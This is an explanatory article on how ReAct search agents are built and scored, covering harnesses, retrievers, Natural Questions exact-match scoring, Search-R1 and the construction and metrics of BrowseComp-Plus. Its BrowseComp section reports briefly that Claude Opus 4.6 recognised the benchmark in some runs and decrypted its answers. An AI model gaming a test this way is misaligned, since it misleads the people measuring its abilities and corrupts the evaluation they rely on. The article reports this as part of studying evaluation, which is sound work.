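# How ReAct search agents are evaluated on browsing and retrieval benchmarks

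## How a ReAct search agent works

A ReAct search agent is a language model that answers questions by alternating between written reasoning and calls to a search tool. The model writes down what it needs to find out, sends a query, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it gives an answer. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) introduced the method and its name, which joins "reasoning" and "acting". Many "deep research" agents, which may run dozens of searches to answer one question, still use some version of it.

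Researchers mostly test these agents on questions with known answers. One common set, Natural Questions, consists of short questions that a Wikipedia page can answer. Another, BrowseComp-Plus, has 830 much harder questions, which the agent must answer from a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. A score on either depends a good deal on parts of the agent other than the language model.

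### One run, step by step

Yao and colleagues wrote several example runs by hand for the language model to imitate. In one of them, the question mentions a musician who wrote a song about Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, and asks whom the show's creator named Milhouse after. In its first thought, the agent reasons that it needs only the page on Milhouse, not one on the musician. Its first action is a search for "Milhouse", which returns the opening of the Wikipedia article. This passage covers the voice actor and the creator but not the origin of the name, so in its second thought the agent reasons that it could look up "named after" on the same page. The lookup returns one sentence, which says that Milhouse was named after Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. The agent draws the conclusion in a third thought and submits "Richard Nixon" as its answer.

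During a run, the language model only generates text. A separate program finds the search request in that text, runs the search, appends the result and calls the model again on the longer text. At the fifth step, the model's input contains the question, four rounds of thoughts and queries, and everything the tools have returned. This accumulated text is called the context, and the context window is the most text the model can take in at once. The trajectory is the full record of a run, from the question through every thought, tool call and result to the final answer.

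The program surrounding the model is called the harness. It includes the instructions, the tools, the limits on length and the method for keeping the context from overflowing. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines an agent as the pair of model and harness. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp-Plus in three harnesses that all searched the same index. Accuracy was 84.70%, 91.45% and 94.94%, the last with their own harness. A leaderboard entry that names only the model can therefore omit a factor that changes accuracy by ten points.

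(The word has a second use, for the software that scores results. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) separates the two by timing: an agent harness works during the task, an evaluation harness afterwards.)

### Retrievers and document readers

The search tool runs a retriever, a program that takes a query, ranks the documents in its collection by likely relevance and returns the top few. One long-standing method, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for the document's length. Other retrievers use an embedding model to turn the query and each document into a vector, a list of numbers, and rank documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. An embedding model can match a search for "reporter" to a page that uses only the word "journalist", which BM25 can't do.

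At this stage the agent rarely gets whole documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sets its retriever to return five documents per query and, to save money, cuts each one to its first 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Documents in the collection average more than 5,000 words, so the agent usually sees only the opening. For 86.5% of the questions, the answer still appears in the opening of at least one document. For the rest, the search tool alone will not show the answer.

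A document reader is a second tool, which takes a document's identifier and returns more of its text. When Chen and colleagues added one, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 35.42% to 43.61%, though the model opened fewer than two documents per question. Document readers differ in what they return. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave their agents one that returns the full text. Among the harnesses that Vuong and colleagues compared, one uses a second language model to extract and summarise the relevant evidence, and another shows fifty lines at a time. Their own harness returns the best-matching passage and the one next to it.

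A run printed by Vuong and colleagues shows why an agent needs to both search and open documents. The question, from BrowseComp-Plus, gives a few biographical facts about an author and asks for the name of a room that the author credited, in the introduction to a bestseller, with getting the book started. GPT-5.4 began with a batch of queries that restated the clues, which turned up Louis Sachar, Kent Haruf and Norman Mailer, all wrong. Some turns later, a search returned two documents on Betty Friedan. The model opened seven documents at once and found that Friedan matched the clues. She was the oldest of three children, was born in Peoria, graduated from Smith College and worked as a reporter for three years. A search for the introduction to *The Feminine Mystique* then returned a snippet from a history of the New York Public Library, which quoted Friedan but cut off before the room's name.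 The model opened that document and read the rest of the sentence, which named the Frederick Lewis Allen Room. The run took ten search calls.

### The 2022 formalism and the first results

Yao and colleagues start from a standard description of an agent. At step *t*, the agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and takes an action aₜ from a set A. It follows a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each action given the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). ReAct's only change is to expand the set of actions to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action âₜ from L is called a thought. It does not affect the environment or return an observation, and is only added to the context, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). For example, after a search for "Milhouse" fetches a page, the model might write the thought that the page does not explain the name. It then chooses its next action based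 on a context that includes that thought.

Since L is unlimited, learning to choose well from it is hard. Yao and colleagues addressed this by using a model that already had strong language abilities, Google's PaLM-540B, and showing it a few worked examples without any further training. They tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and FEVER, which has claims to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The prompts included six examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER.

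The model had three actions. *Search* returned the first five sentences of a named Wikipedia page or, if no such page existed, five similar titles. *Lookup* returned the next sentence containing a given string, like the find function in a browser. *Finish* submitted the answer. Yao and colleagues kept these tools weaker than the retrievers of the time to force the model to reason its way to the right page.

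"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" compares ReAct with versions of the same prompt that leave parts out. The HotpotQA column below uses exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer, ignoring minor differences such as capitalization and punctuation.

| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
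| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning only, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then reasoning majority | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Reasoning majority first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

The last two rows combine ReAct with majority voting. The first used the majority vote when ReAct had no answer within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. The second used ReAct when no answer won at least half of the votes, which suggests that the model could not answer confidently from memory.

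ReAct beat acting alone on both datasets, which is evidence that the thoughts help. On HotpotQA, it did slightly worse than the same model answering from memory. I would not rely on gaps this small, because the code page for the paper, *ReAct Prompting*, gives ReAct 29.4 on a random 500 HotpotQA questions, two points above the main result and level with reasoning only. All the prompted methods were far behind specialised systems, which reached 67.5 and 89.5. Those systems were trained on roughly 140,000 and 90,000 examples, according to Yao and Cao (2022), a summary of the work for Google's research blog.

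The scores are now history, but the errors behind them are still instructive. Yao and colleagues sampled 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA runs from ReAct, and as many from reasoning only, and labelled them by hand. Among ReAct's failures, 47% were errors of reasoning, including a pattern in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. None came from invented facts, which accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning only. (Neither 47% nor 23% of fifty is a whole number, so the count must have been slightly different. With samples this small, any of these shares could easily be ten points off.)

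The remaining 29% of ReAct's failures were correct answers marked wrong because they did not match the label exactly. Some labels were also out of date. For example, one question asked for the size of a hotel that had expanded since the label was written.

### How agents in 2026 differ

PaLM-540B learned the format of a tool call from the examples in its prompt. Developers now train models to produce tool calls in a fixed, structured form, and the harness supplies a machine-readable description of each tool. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) calls its version ReAct-FC, for function calls. A single call can often carry several queries, as in the Friedan run. But in Liu and Zhu's tests, about one in nine searches attempted by Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight search model, never reached the retriever because the model sent its queries as a list and the harness accepted only a single string.

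Many models also get specific training in search. Yao and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, fine-tuning smaller PaLM models on 3,000 successful trajectories. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on ReAct runs then beat every prompting method on a model nearly eight times its size. *VSearcher* (2026) starts similarly, training a new model on a stronger model's runs that ended in correct answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and training makes its rewarded behaviour more likely. *LexiHorizon* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to an agent that can also read PDFs and run Python code. By contrast, the agent in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) has no document reader, and its search tool returns cleaned passages directly.

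Runs have become much longer too. The six agents that Liu and Zhu ran on BrowseComp-Plus made a median of 14 to 33 search calls per question, with a limit of 128 turns and 150 minutes. *OpenResearcher* (2026) reports that even a strong model often needs dozens of tool calls on hard questions, and sometimes more than 100. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) allows up to 1,000 steps.

At those lengths the context can outgrow the window, and harnesses handle this differently. ReAct-FC keeps everything. The harness in *REDSearcher* (2026) deletes all the earlier thoughts, calls and results when the context passes a set threshold, then restarts the agent with the question and a minimal description of the task. This frees up room to keep searching, but the agent loses what it had found.

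### What a run leaves behind

Chen and colleagues prompt agents on BrowseComp-Plus to give an explanation that cites documents by number, a short exact answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. GPT-5.4, for example, answered "Frederick Lewis Allen Room" with 98% confidence. A run that reaches a limit first may end without an answer, and Liu and Zhu record such runs as incomplete.

Researchers can also score the trajectory. They can check the list of documents the searches returned to see whether the agent ever retrieved the evidence, regardless of its final answer.

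Researchers also measure the cost of a run in search calls, tokens or money. At 2025 prices, Chen and colleagues paid $360.71 to run GPT-5 with their best retriever on 830 questions, or about 43 cents each, and it answered 70.12% correctly. The same test with Claude Opus 4 cost $1,842.48, or about $2.20 a question, and it answered 36.14% correctly.

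## Natural Questions and exact-match scoring

Natural Questions is a set of questions that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. Google researchers released it in 2019 as a reading test in which a system received a question and a page and had to pick out the answer. Search agents are tested on a harder version that omits the page, so they have to find the right passage in Wikipedia. A short script then compares the final answer with a list of reference strings. The script takes very little compute and always gives the same score to the same answer, but it rejects many correct answers.

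### How Google collected the questions

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from queries of eight or more words that several people had sent to Google within a short period. They used simple wording rules to remove most of the queries that were not questions, then kept only the remaining queries for which Google returned a Wikipedia page in its top five results.

About 50 annotators worked through the question-page pairs, spending an average of 80 seconds on each. An annotator first decided whether the question made sense and asked for a fact. If it did, they marked a long answer, usually one paragraph with all the necessary information, and then a short answer inside it. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer is "jet-black". Annotators found a short answer, or a plain yes or no, for 36% of the examples.

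The public release of Natural Questions has 307,373 training questions with one annotation each and 7,830 development questions with five annotations each. Lee and colleagues made the open version, NQ-Open, the same year. Its 3,610 test questions come from the development set, and the reference answers are the short strings that the annotators marked. Some questions have several references. For example, "Who is the owner of reading football club" has four, all different ways of writing two people's names.

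### Normalisation, exact match and F1

Researchers took the scoring script from SQuAD, an earlier reading test (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*). The script first normalises the agent's answer and every reference answer by converting them to lower case and deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

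Exact match is then a yes-or-no test. If *a* is the normalised answer and G is the set of normalised references:

EM(*a*, G) = 1 if *a* equals some *g* in G, and 0 otherwise.

Token-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The script splits both strings into words and counts the words they have in common, *c*. Precision P is the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

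P = *c* / |*a*|,  R = *c* / |*g*|,  F1(*a*, *g*) = 2PR / (P + R) = 2*c* / (|*a*| + |*g*|)

Here |*a*| and |*g*| are the number of words in each string. If a question has several references, the script keeps the highest F1. The benchmark score is the average over all questions for both exact match and F1.

One test question is "where does the story the great gatsby take place". In *AetherSearch Eval*, a public copy of the test items, the only reference answer is "Long Island of 1922". Suppose an agent answers "Long Island, New York", which is correct. Normalisation turns the two strings into "long island new york" and "long island of 1922". Exact match gives 0 because the strings differ, and P, R and F1 are all 0.5 because each string shares two of its four words with the other. The agent would have to include the year to get full marks, although the question asks only for a place.

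F1 can also give credit to a wrong answer. The wrong answer "Rhode Island" would share one word with the reference and get an F1 of 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.33.

Normalisation solves only the easiest cases. It makes "the Indian Ocean" match "Indian ocean". But Kamalloo and colleagues list a mismatch between "s-block" and "s block", which normalisation doesn't fix because deleting the hyphen produces "sblock".

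### Search-R1

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used exact match as both the test metric and the training reward. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, to search while reasoning. The model works in a ReAct loop of up to four actions. Each search uses the embedding model E5 to retrieve the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

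The reward is the exact-match score of the final answer, 1 or 0, so the model gets no credit for a good query or a correct intermediate step. Jin and colleagues trained on the combined training questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and they adjusted the model only on the text it had written itself, not on the retrieved passages. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the passages too, its Natural Questions score was 38.8% rather than 48.0%.

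The table shows exact match on Natural Questions at three model sizes.

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 10.6 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| One search, then answer, no training | 34.8 | 34.9 | 32.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.6 | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Search-R1 | 40.6 | 48.0 | 48.6 |

The fairest comparison for the 7B model is between the version trained without search, which scored 29.7%, and the version trained with it, which scored 48.0%. Both trained on the same questions with the same kind of reward, so search added about 18 points. The gain looks almost twice as large when measured from the untrained model's 13.4%, but some of that gain is probably due to phrasing. Reinforcement learning without search more than doubled the score, and a model can learn from an exact-match reward to write answers the way the annotators did. The untrained model's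 score also fell from 13.4% to 4.8% when the prompt asked it to reason before answering, which suggests that phrasing affects the score, since the prompt can't have reduced what the model knew.

Search-R1 also has more than one Natural Questions score, depending on the starting model and the training algorithm, so a quoted score should come with both. The 48.0% came from training the base model with PPO. Training the instruction-tuned model with PPO gave 39.3%. GRPO gave 39.5% with the base model and 42.9% with the instruction-tuned one.

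### Two search agents from 2026

Later researchers reused this set-up, which helped make Natural Questions a routine test for trained search agents. In *CoSearch*, Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026) used the test questions from Search-R1 and the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Their agent follows a ReAct loop with up to six searches. They also trained a second model to pick five of the 50 retrieved passages for the agent.

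They report F1 rather than exact match, so their numbers can't go in the table above. On Natural Questions, their 7B agent got 58.2%, against 55.6% for Search-R1 and 27.9% for the same model answering directly. When they artificially moved any retrieved passage containing the reference answer to the top of the ranking, F1 reached only 68.0%.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, tested a wider range of models on 500 randomly chosen questions, with up to 30 tool calls each. They instructed every model to give only a word, phrase or number as its final answer. CAFE is a 7B agent that can pause during a run to request a critique of its search, which the same model writes. Natural Questions was out of domain for CAFE, whose in-domain benchmark is 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions require facts from several pages.

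| Model | Natural Questions, exact match (%) | Natural Questions, F1 (%) | 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 31.6 | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 31.2 | 42.6 | 67.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8 | 42.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.8 | 53.0 | 63.8 |
| CAFE (7B) | 40.8 | 49.2 | 84.0 |

GPT-5-Mini and an untrained 7B model from 2024 score about the same on Natural Questions, but 23 points apart on the questions that need several pages, so they are probably not equally good at finding facts. The ranking at the top also depends on the scoring rule, with CAFE leading on exact match and Gemini on F1. With 500 questions, a score near 40% has a sampling error of about four points either way, so a one-point lead is not evidence that one model is better. The commercial models here are small ones from 2025, and the table does not show how the strongest models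 of late 2026 would score.

### One lookup is usually enough

The questions are easy to search for because Google kept only those that brought up a Wikipedia page near the top of the results when typed into a search engine. In Jin and colleagues' results, a single search raised the untrained 7B model's score from 13.4% to 34.9%. Training Search-R1 with five passages per search instead of three made almost no difference on Natural Questions (47.9% against 48.0%).

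Natural Questions does little to test whether an agent can plan a long search or recover from a bad start, because its questions need a single lookup. Liu and colleagues found that CAFE beat Search-R1 by an average of 7.4 points of exact match across four sets of multi-step questions, and by 1.3 points across three sets of single-lookup questions, including Natural Questions.

A correct answer doesn't show that the search worked, because models can answer some of these questions from memory. Liu and colleagues separately checked whether each answer contained a factual claim that the retrieved text did not support. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, their method cut the share of such answers on Natural Questions by 10.8 points. Exact match rose by only 2.4 points, so it did not reflect most of that improvement.

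### Old, wrong and missing labels

Many of the questions ask about the present, but their answers date from around 2018. In *AetherSearch Eval*, the correct release date for "the next deadpool movie" is May 18, 2018. The "most current" version of Adobe Flash Player is 28.0.0.137, although Adobe discontinued the product at the end of 2020. The answer to "who is the president of usa right now" is Donald Trump, which was correct when the annotators marked it, then wrong for four years, and is now correct again.

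An agent that searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia has a fair chance of finding the Natural Questions answers. An agent with live web access, or a model with more recent training data, can lose marks for giving a correct, up-to-date answer. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) dropped 590 of the 3,610 questions (about one in six) before marking, because the answer changes over time or the question-answer pair was evidently faulty.

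Some labels were wrong from the start. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had four experts check a sample of the annotators' short answers, and the experts judged 51% clearly correct, 33% correct but debatable and 16% wrong. Label errors probably affect scores on the open test somewhat less than those percentages would, since it accepts an answer from any of five annotators.

Even five annotators can't list every good answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave some questions to 25 people and got 11 different correct answers to one of the questions, "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Six people marked "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs". Others marked longer phrases about valves and pulmonary arteries, and five thought the page had no adequate short answer. Normalisation merges "the lungs" with "lungs" but leaves "to the lungs" separate.

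### What people find when they re-mark the answers

Kamalloo and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 301 random questions from the open version and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged each answer, using a search engine and without knowing which system had written it. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person settled those.

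Accuracy across the twelve systems was 24 points higher on average with human markers than under exact match. Ten of the systems were built to retrieve Wikipedia passages, and these gained between 13 and 22 points. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answering from memory. With no examples in its prompt, InstructGPT scored 12.6% on exact match and 71.4% with human markers. With 64 sample questions and answers in the prompt, it scored 33.9% and 75.8%. The examples added 21 points by exact match but only four by human judgment, so they mostly taught the model how to word an answer.

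The re-marking also changed the order of the systems, moving InstructGPT with examples from second from last on exact match to first. Across the 12 systems, the exact-match and human rankings were only weakly correlated (a Kendall correlation of 0.23, where 1 means the same order). When Kamalloo and colleagues replaced exact match with a language model judge, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.75, though the judge also accepted 30 long answers that contained unsupported claims.

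More than half of the mismatches were answers with the same meaning in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Others were correct answers missing from the references. For example, one question asks for an earlier name of Beijing, and the references include "Peking" but not "Jicheng". Yao and colleagues found the same kind of failure on HotpotQA in 2022.

Wang and colleagues found smaller gaps between string matching and human marking on the 3,020 questions they kept. Bing Chat, which searched the web, scored 65.4% by string matching and 79.9% with human markers. GPT-4 scored 61.8% and 78.8%, and a retrieval system trained on the dataset scored 59.2% and 68.9%. The gaps were smaller partly because Wang and colleagues used a looser rule for the chat models, counting an answer as right if it contained a reference string anywhere.

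Their markers also followed the reference answers closely. For the question of where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, the reference answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". GPT-3.5 answered that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side, which the markers called incorrect although it is true in the novel.

Both studies date from 2023, and neither covers a trained search agent like Search-R1. If re-grading raised Search-R1's score about as much as it did for the retrieval systems in Kamalloo and colleagues' study, its 48.0% would become 60% to 70%. That is a rough guess. Search-R1 learned from an exact-match reward, so its answers may already be closer to the labels than the other systems' answers.

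The same reward can also teach a model that a correct answer is wrong. Jin and colleagues include a failed example, from outside Natural Questions, in which the agent was asked for the title of Weezer's first album. The retrieved passage described the album as self-titled and often called "The Blue Album". The agent answered "Weezer", the actual title, but scored 0 because the reference answer was "The Blue Album".

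## BrowseComp-Plus and its score sheet

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test long searches, which Natural Questions does not require. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. BrowseComp-Plus keeps 830 of the questions and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so researchers can score the documents an agent retrieves as well as its answers.

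### BrowseComp and the live web

According to InfoQ's news report *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, each BrowseComp question writer started with a fact as the answer, then combined several characteristics that each fit many candidates. One question asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. Anyone who has the title can check it by looking up the authors, but there is no obvious first query for finding it.

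To show that each question was hard, the writers also had to check that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent all failed on it, and that the answer did not appear on the first page of results for any of five different Google searches. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes to answer. Chen and colleagues think a person with a search engine could need over two hours. At launch, Deep Research solved about half of the questions.

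Laboratories run BrowseComp by giving an agent a web search tool and grading its final answers. Web pages appear, change and disappear, so a question can become easier or harder between runs. Search companies also don't publish their ranking methods and can change them at any time. Chen and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 59.9% with Google's search service, and at 55.90% or 70.12% on their own document collection, depending on the retriever. A ten-point gap between two published BrowseComp scores could therefore come entirely from the search tools.

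Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have also leaked onto the public web through papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where an agent can come across them during a test. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

### From 1,266 questions to 830

BrowseComp comes with questions and answers but no supporting documents, so Chen and colleagues had to find them. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to search the web for pages that supported the answer. For every clue, o3 had to list a web address and the passage that proved the clue. For the bread question, the evidence is a page for the publication, a staff page from an institute in West Bengal, and a research officer's profile that lists a 2009 PhD from University College Dublin.

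Chen and colleagues lost about a third of the questions on the way to the final set.

| Stage | Questions lost | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | | 1,266 |
| o3 gave no usable evidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| At least one cited page would not download, or did not exist | 137 | 1,005 |
| Human check | 175 | 830 |

Fourteen university students from an information retrieval research group did the human check. Six had a PhD in the field or were working towards one. For each clue, they had to mark the passage in the document that justified it. They then decided whether the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. If not, they had to search the web for at least 20 minutes before giving up on the question. The work took more than 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question.

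The quality check was fairly small. The group discussed ten examples from each student and found over 80% agreement. Any student who made a mistake then rechecked all their earlier labels.

Most of the 175 questions failed because neither o3 nor the student could complete the evidence. The group also removed questions that needed distances from Google Maps, questions with several valid answers, and some that were wrong. One of the wrong questions asked for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name.

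The students also marked which evidence documents were gold documents, meaning that they contain the final answer, though not necessarily word for word. For example, if a question asks how many publications someone has and the answer is 7, a page listing the seven publications is a gold document even if the number never appears on it.

Chen and colleagues then needed distractors, documents that look relevant but don't help. They had GPT-4o split each question into simpler ones, about seven on average. For example, one sub-question from the bread question was "What research publications mention Cultural traditions?" They searched Google for each sub-question and added the pages from up to 100 results to the collection. Many of the distractors therefore match one clue but not the others, which makes them harder to dismiss than random pages.

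The final collection has 100,195 documents. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of them gold, and 76.28 distractors. (That makes only about 68,000 documents for 830 questions. The rest probably come from the questions that were dropped, since Chen and colleagues describe collecting distractors for every BrowseComp question.)

Chen and colleagues tested the collection in two ways. First, they gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, and it answered 93.49% correctly. The students reviewed the remaining questions and confirmed that the documents were enough to answer those too, which is good evidence that the questions are answerable from the collection. Second, the researchers added millions of educational web pages, which made the collection almost 100 times larger. With the embedding retriever, accuracy fell from 10.36% to 7.11% for Qwen3-32B and from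 10.36% to 8.33% for Search-R1. The researchers conclude that the smaller collection is hard enough. However, both agents were weak and made fewer than two searches per question, so the test shows little about how a strong agent would do in the larger collection.

BrowseComp-Plus keeps only the BrowseComp questions whose evidence is on ordinary web pages that a script could download and that o3 or a student could find. Because these questions are not a random sample of BrowseComp, an agent's score on BrowseComp-Plus does not estimate its score on BrowseComp.

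### The prompt and the search tool

Chen and colleagues give nearly every model the same prompt, which describes the model as a deep research agent and instructs it to reason and use the search tool step by step, any number of times. The prompt also includes a request for a final response with a cited explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. It is OpenAI's original BrowseComp prompt with two changes, the instruction to use the search tool and the request for citations. Search-R1 keeps the prompt it was trained with, which does not include a request for a confidence score, so it has no calibration error on the score sheet.

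By default, the agent has no document reader and sees only the 512-token excerpts that the search tool returns. Scores from agents with a document reader or longer excerpts are not directly comparable with scores from this default setup.

### Six numbers

The score sheet has six numbers for each pairing of a model and a retriever, and three of them depend on the evidence labels. For one question, let E be the set of evidence documents, R the set of documents the agent's searches returned at any point in the run, and C the set of documents its explanation cites.

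- **Accuracy** is the share of questions whose final answer a judge, itself a language model, marks as correct.
- **Evidence recall** is |R ∩ E| / |E|, the share of the evidence documents that the searches returned, averaged over the questions.
- **Search calls** is the average number of searches per question.
- **Calibration error** is the average gap between the confidence that the agent states and how often it is right.
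- **Citation recall** is |C ∩ E| / |E|, the share of the evidence documents that the explanation cites.
- **Cited ratio** is the share of the evidence documents returned by the searches that the explanation goes on to cite.

In an invented example, a question asks for the name of a ship and has six evidence documents. The agent makes eight searches, which return 40 results. Many of these are repeats, so the agent sees 28 different documents, including four of the six evidence documents. It correctly answers "Marlin" with 90% confidence. Its explanation cites five documents, three of which are evidence documents.

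The run counts as one correct answer and eight search calls. Evidence recall is 4/6 (67%), citation recall is 3/6 (50%), and the cited ratio is 3/4 (75%). Calibration error can't be computed from a single run, because the agent's 90% confidence can only be compared with how often it is right across many answers.

The agent got the answer without two of the evidence documents. This is common because an agent can often identify the right ship before it has confirmed every clue. Its two useless citations didn't lower its scores, because none of the six numbers measures wrong citations. If it had cited all 28 documents, its cited ratio would have been 100%.

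### GPT-5's results

GPT-5 had the best results in Chen and colleagues' paper when it searched with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model from Alibaba.

| Measure | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.12% | 582 of 830 questions |
| Evidence recall | 78.98% | Roughly 4.8 of 6.1 evidence documents |
| Search calls | 21.74 | Up to about 109 results per question, with repeats |
| Calibration error | 9.11% | Stated confidence was about nine points off, on average |
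| Citation recall | 61.05% | Roughly 3.7 of 6.1 evidence documents |
| Cited ratio | 77.30% | Cited about three in four of the evidence documents it retrieved |

The last number is citation recall divided by evidence recall (61.05 / 78.98 = 0.773), so it adds no information to the others. The same division gives the cited ratios for the other models.

The 70.12% comes partly from memory, since GPT-5 answered 26.18% of the questions correctly with no search tool. o3 answered 19.52% correctly without one, and none of the other eight models got above 7.47%. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and o3 may have seen BrowseComp during training. If so, their scores overstate how well they search, though it is not clear by how much, since they might have found many of the same answers by searching.

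Agents with similar scores in one column can differ in the others. With the same retriever, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had almost the same evidence recall (50.84% and 52.63%). The OpenAI model answered more questions correctly (42.89% against 36.14%), but Opus 4 cited more of the evidence it had retrieved (72.13% against 55.73%), so a reader would have found its explanations easier to check.

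### Gaps in the evidence labels

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the collection probably contains useful documents that nobody marked. Checking every document against every question would take about 83 million comparisons. An agent that proves a clue with an unmarked page gets no credit for it in evidence recall or citation recall, even if its answer is correct. Recall is therefore better for comparing agents than for judging how much of the useful material an agent found.

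BrowseComp-Plus also acknowledges that using o3 to help choose the evidence may have introduced a bias towards pages that o3 finds easily. The students replaced many of o3's suggestions, but they started from its list. o3 is also one of the agents tested, and it and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, have the highest recall on the score sheet. They may simply be better at searching. GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, had lower recall than Opus 4 with the embedding retriever, so there is no sign that all of OpenAI's models have an advantage, but an advantage for o3 itself is harder to rule out.

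The collection is also text only, so it leaves out interactive pages, images, video and PDFs that have not been converted to text. Because every question has a short answer, the benchmark does not test how well an agent writes a long report on an open question, a common use of deep research products.

### The judge

Exact match would work badly because the agents write full responses, so Chen and colleagues follow BrowseComp and use a language model, GPT-4.1, as the judge. Its prompt contains the question, the agent's response and the reference answer. The judge extracts the final answer from the response, explains whether it differs meaningfully from the reference, and then marks it "yes" or "no".

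The prompt tells the judge not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the reference. Numbers can be off by a small margin, but any inconsistency or ambiguity means a "no". The judge only compares the two answers and has no access to the documents, so a lucky guess gets full marks, and a correct answer is marked wrong if the reference is wrong.

The judge also records the agent's stated confidence, or 100% if the agent doesn't state one. This default can increase the agent's calibration error.

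To check the judge, Chen and colleagues marked the same responses in two other ways. The first was substring match, which counts a response as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. The second used the same judge prompt with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The table shows accuracy for five agents with the Qwen3-Embedding-8B retriever.

| Agent | Substring match (%) | GPT-4.1 judge (%) | Qwen3-32B judge (%) |
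|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.18 | 70.12 | 71.69 |
| o3 | 60.48 | 63.49 | 65.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.73 | 36.75 | 37.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.46 | 35.42 | 36.39 |
| Search-R1 (32B) | 11.81 | 10.36 | 11.08 |

The same GPT-5 responses yield 541 correct answers by the first method, 582 by the second and 595 by the third. Substring match misses correct answers in a different format, such as a date written another way. It can also count wrong responses as correct, as it seems to with Search-R1, probably because a response can mention the right answer without settling on it.

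Qwen3-32B is a slightly more lenient judge than GPT-4.1. It gave a higher score in 32 of the 36 pairings of model and retriever that Chen and colleagues tested, usually by less than two points. They call the two judges and substring match consistent, and after reading the responses themselves, they favoured the judges over substring match. They don't report how often either judge agreed with a person, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

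The grading method can also change the order of the agents. GPT-4.1 scores higher than Sonnet 4 by substring match but lower under both judges. The gaps are about one to two points, so they could be due to chance.

Scores in the paper and on the leaderboard aren't directly comparable because they come from different judges. The paper's main results use GPT-4.1, while the official ranking, Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard*, now prioritizes Qwen3-32B because OpenAI may not keep GPT-4.1 available. The same GPT-5 run therefore has an accuracy of 70.12% in the paper and 71.69% on the leaderboard. A new agent that scored 71% with the Qwen3-32B judge would be above GPT-5's score in the paper but below its score on the leaderboard.

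### The newest scores

The GPT-5 results date from August 2025. The table shows some later entries in Tevatron's leaderboard data.

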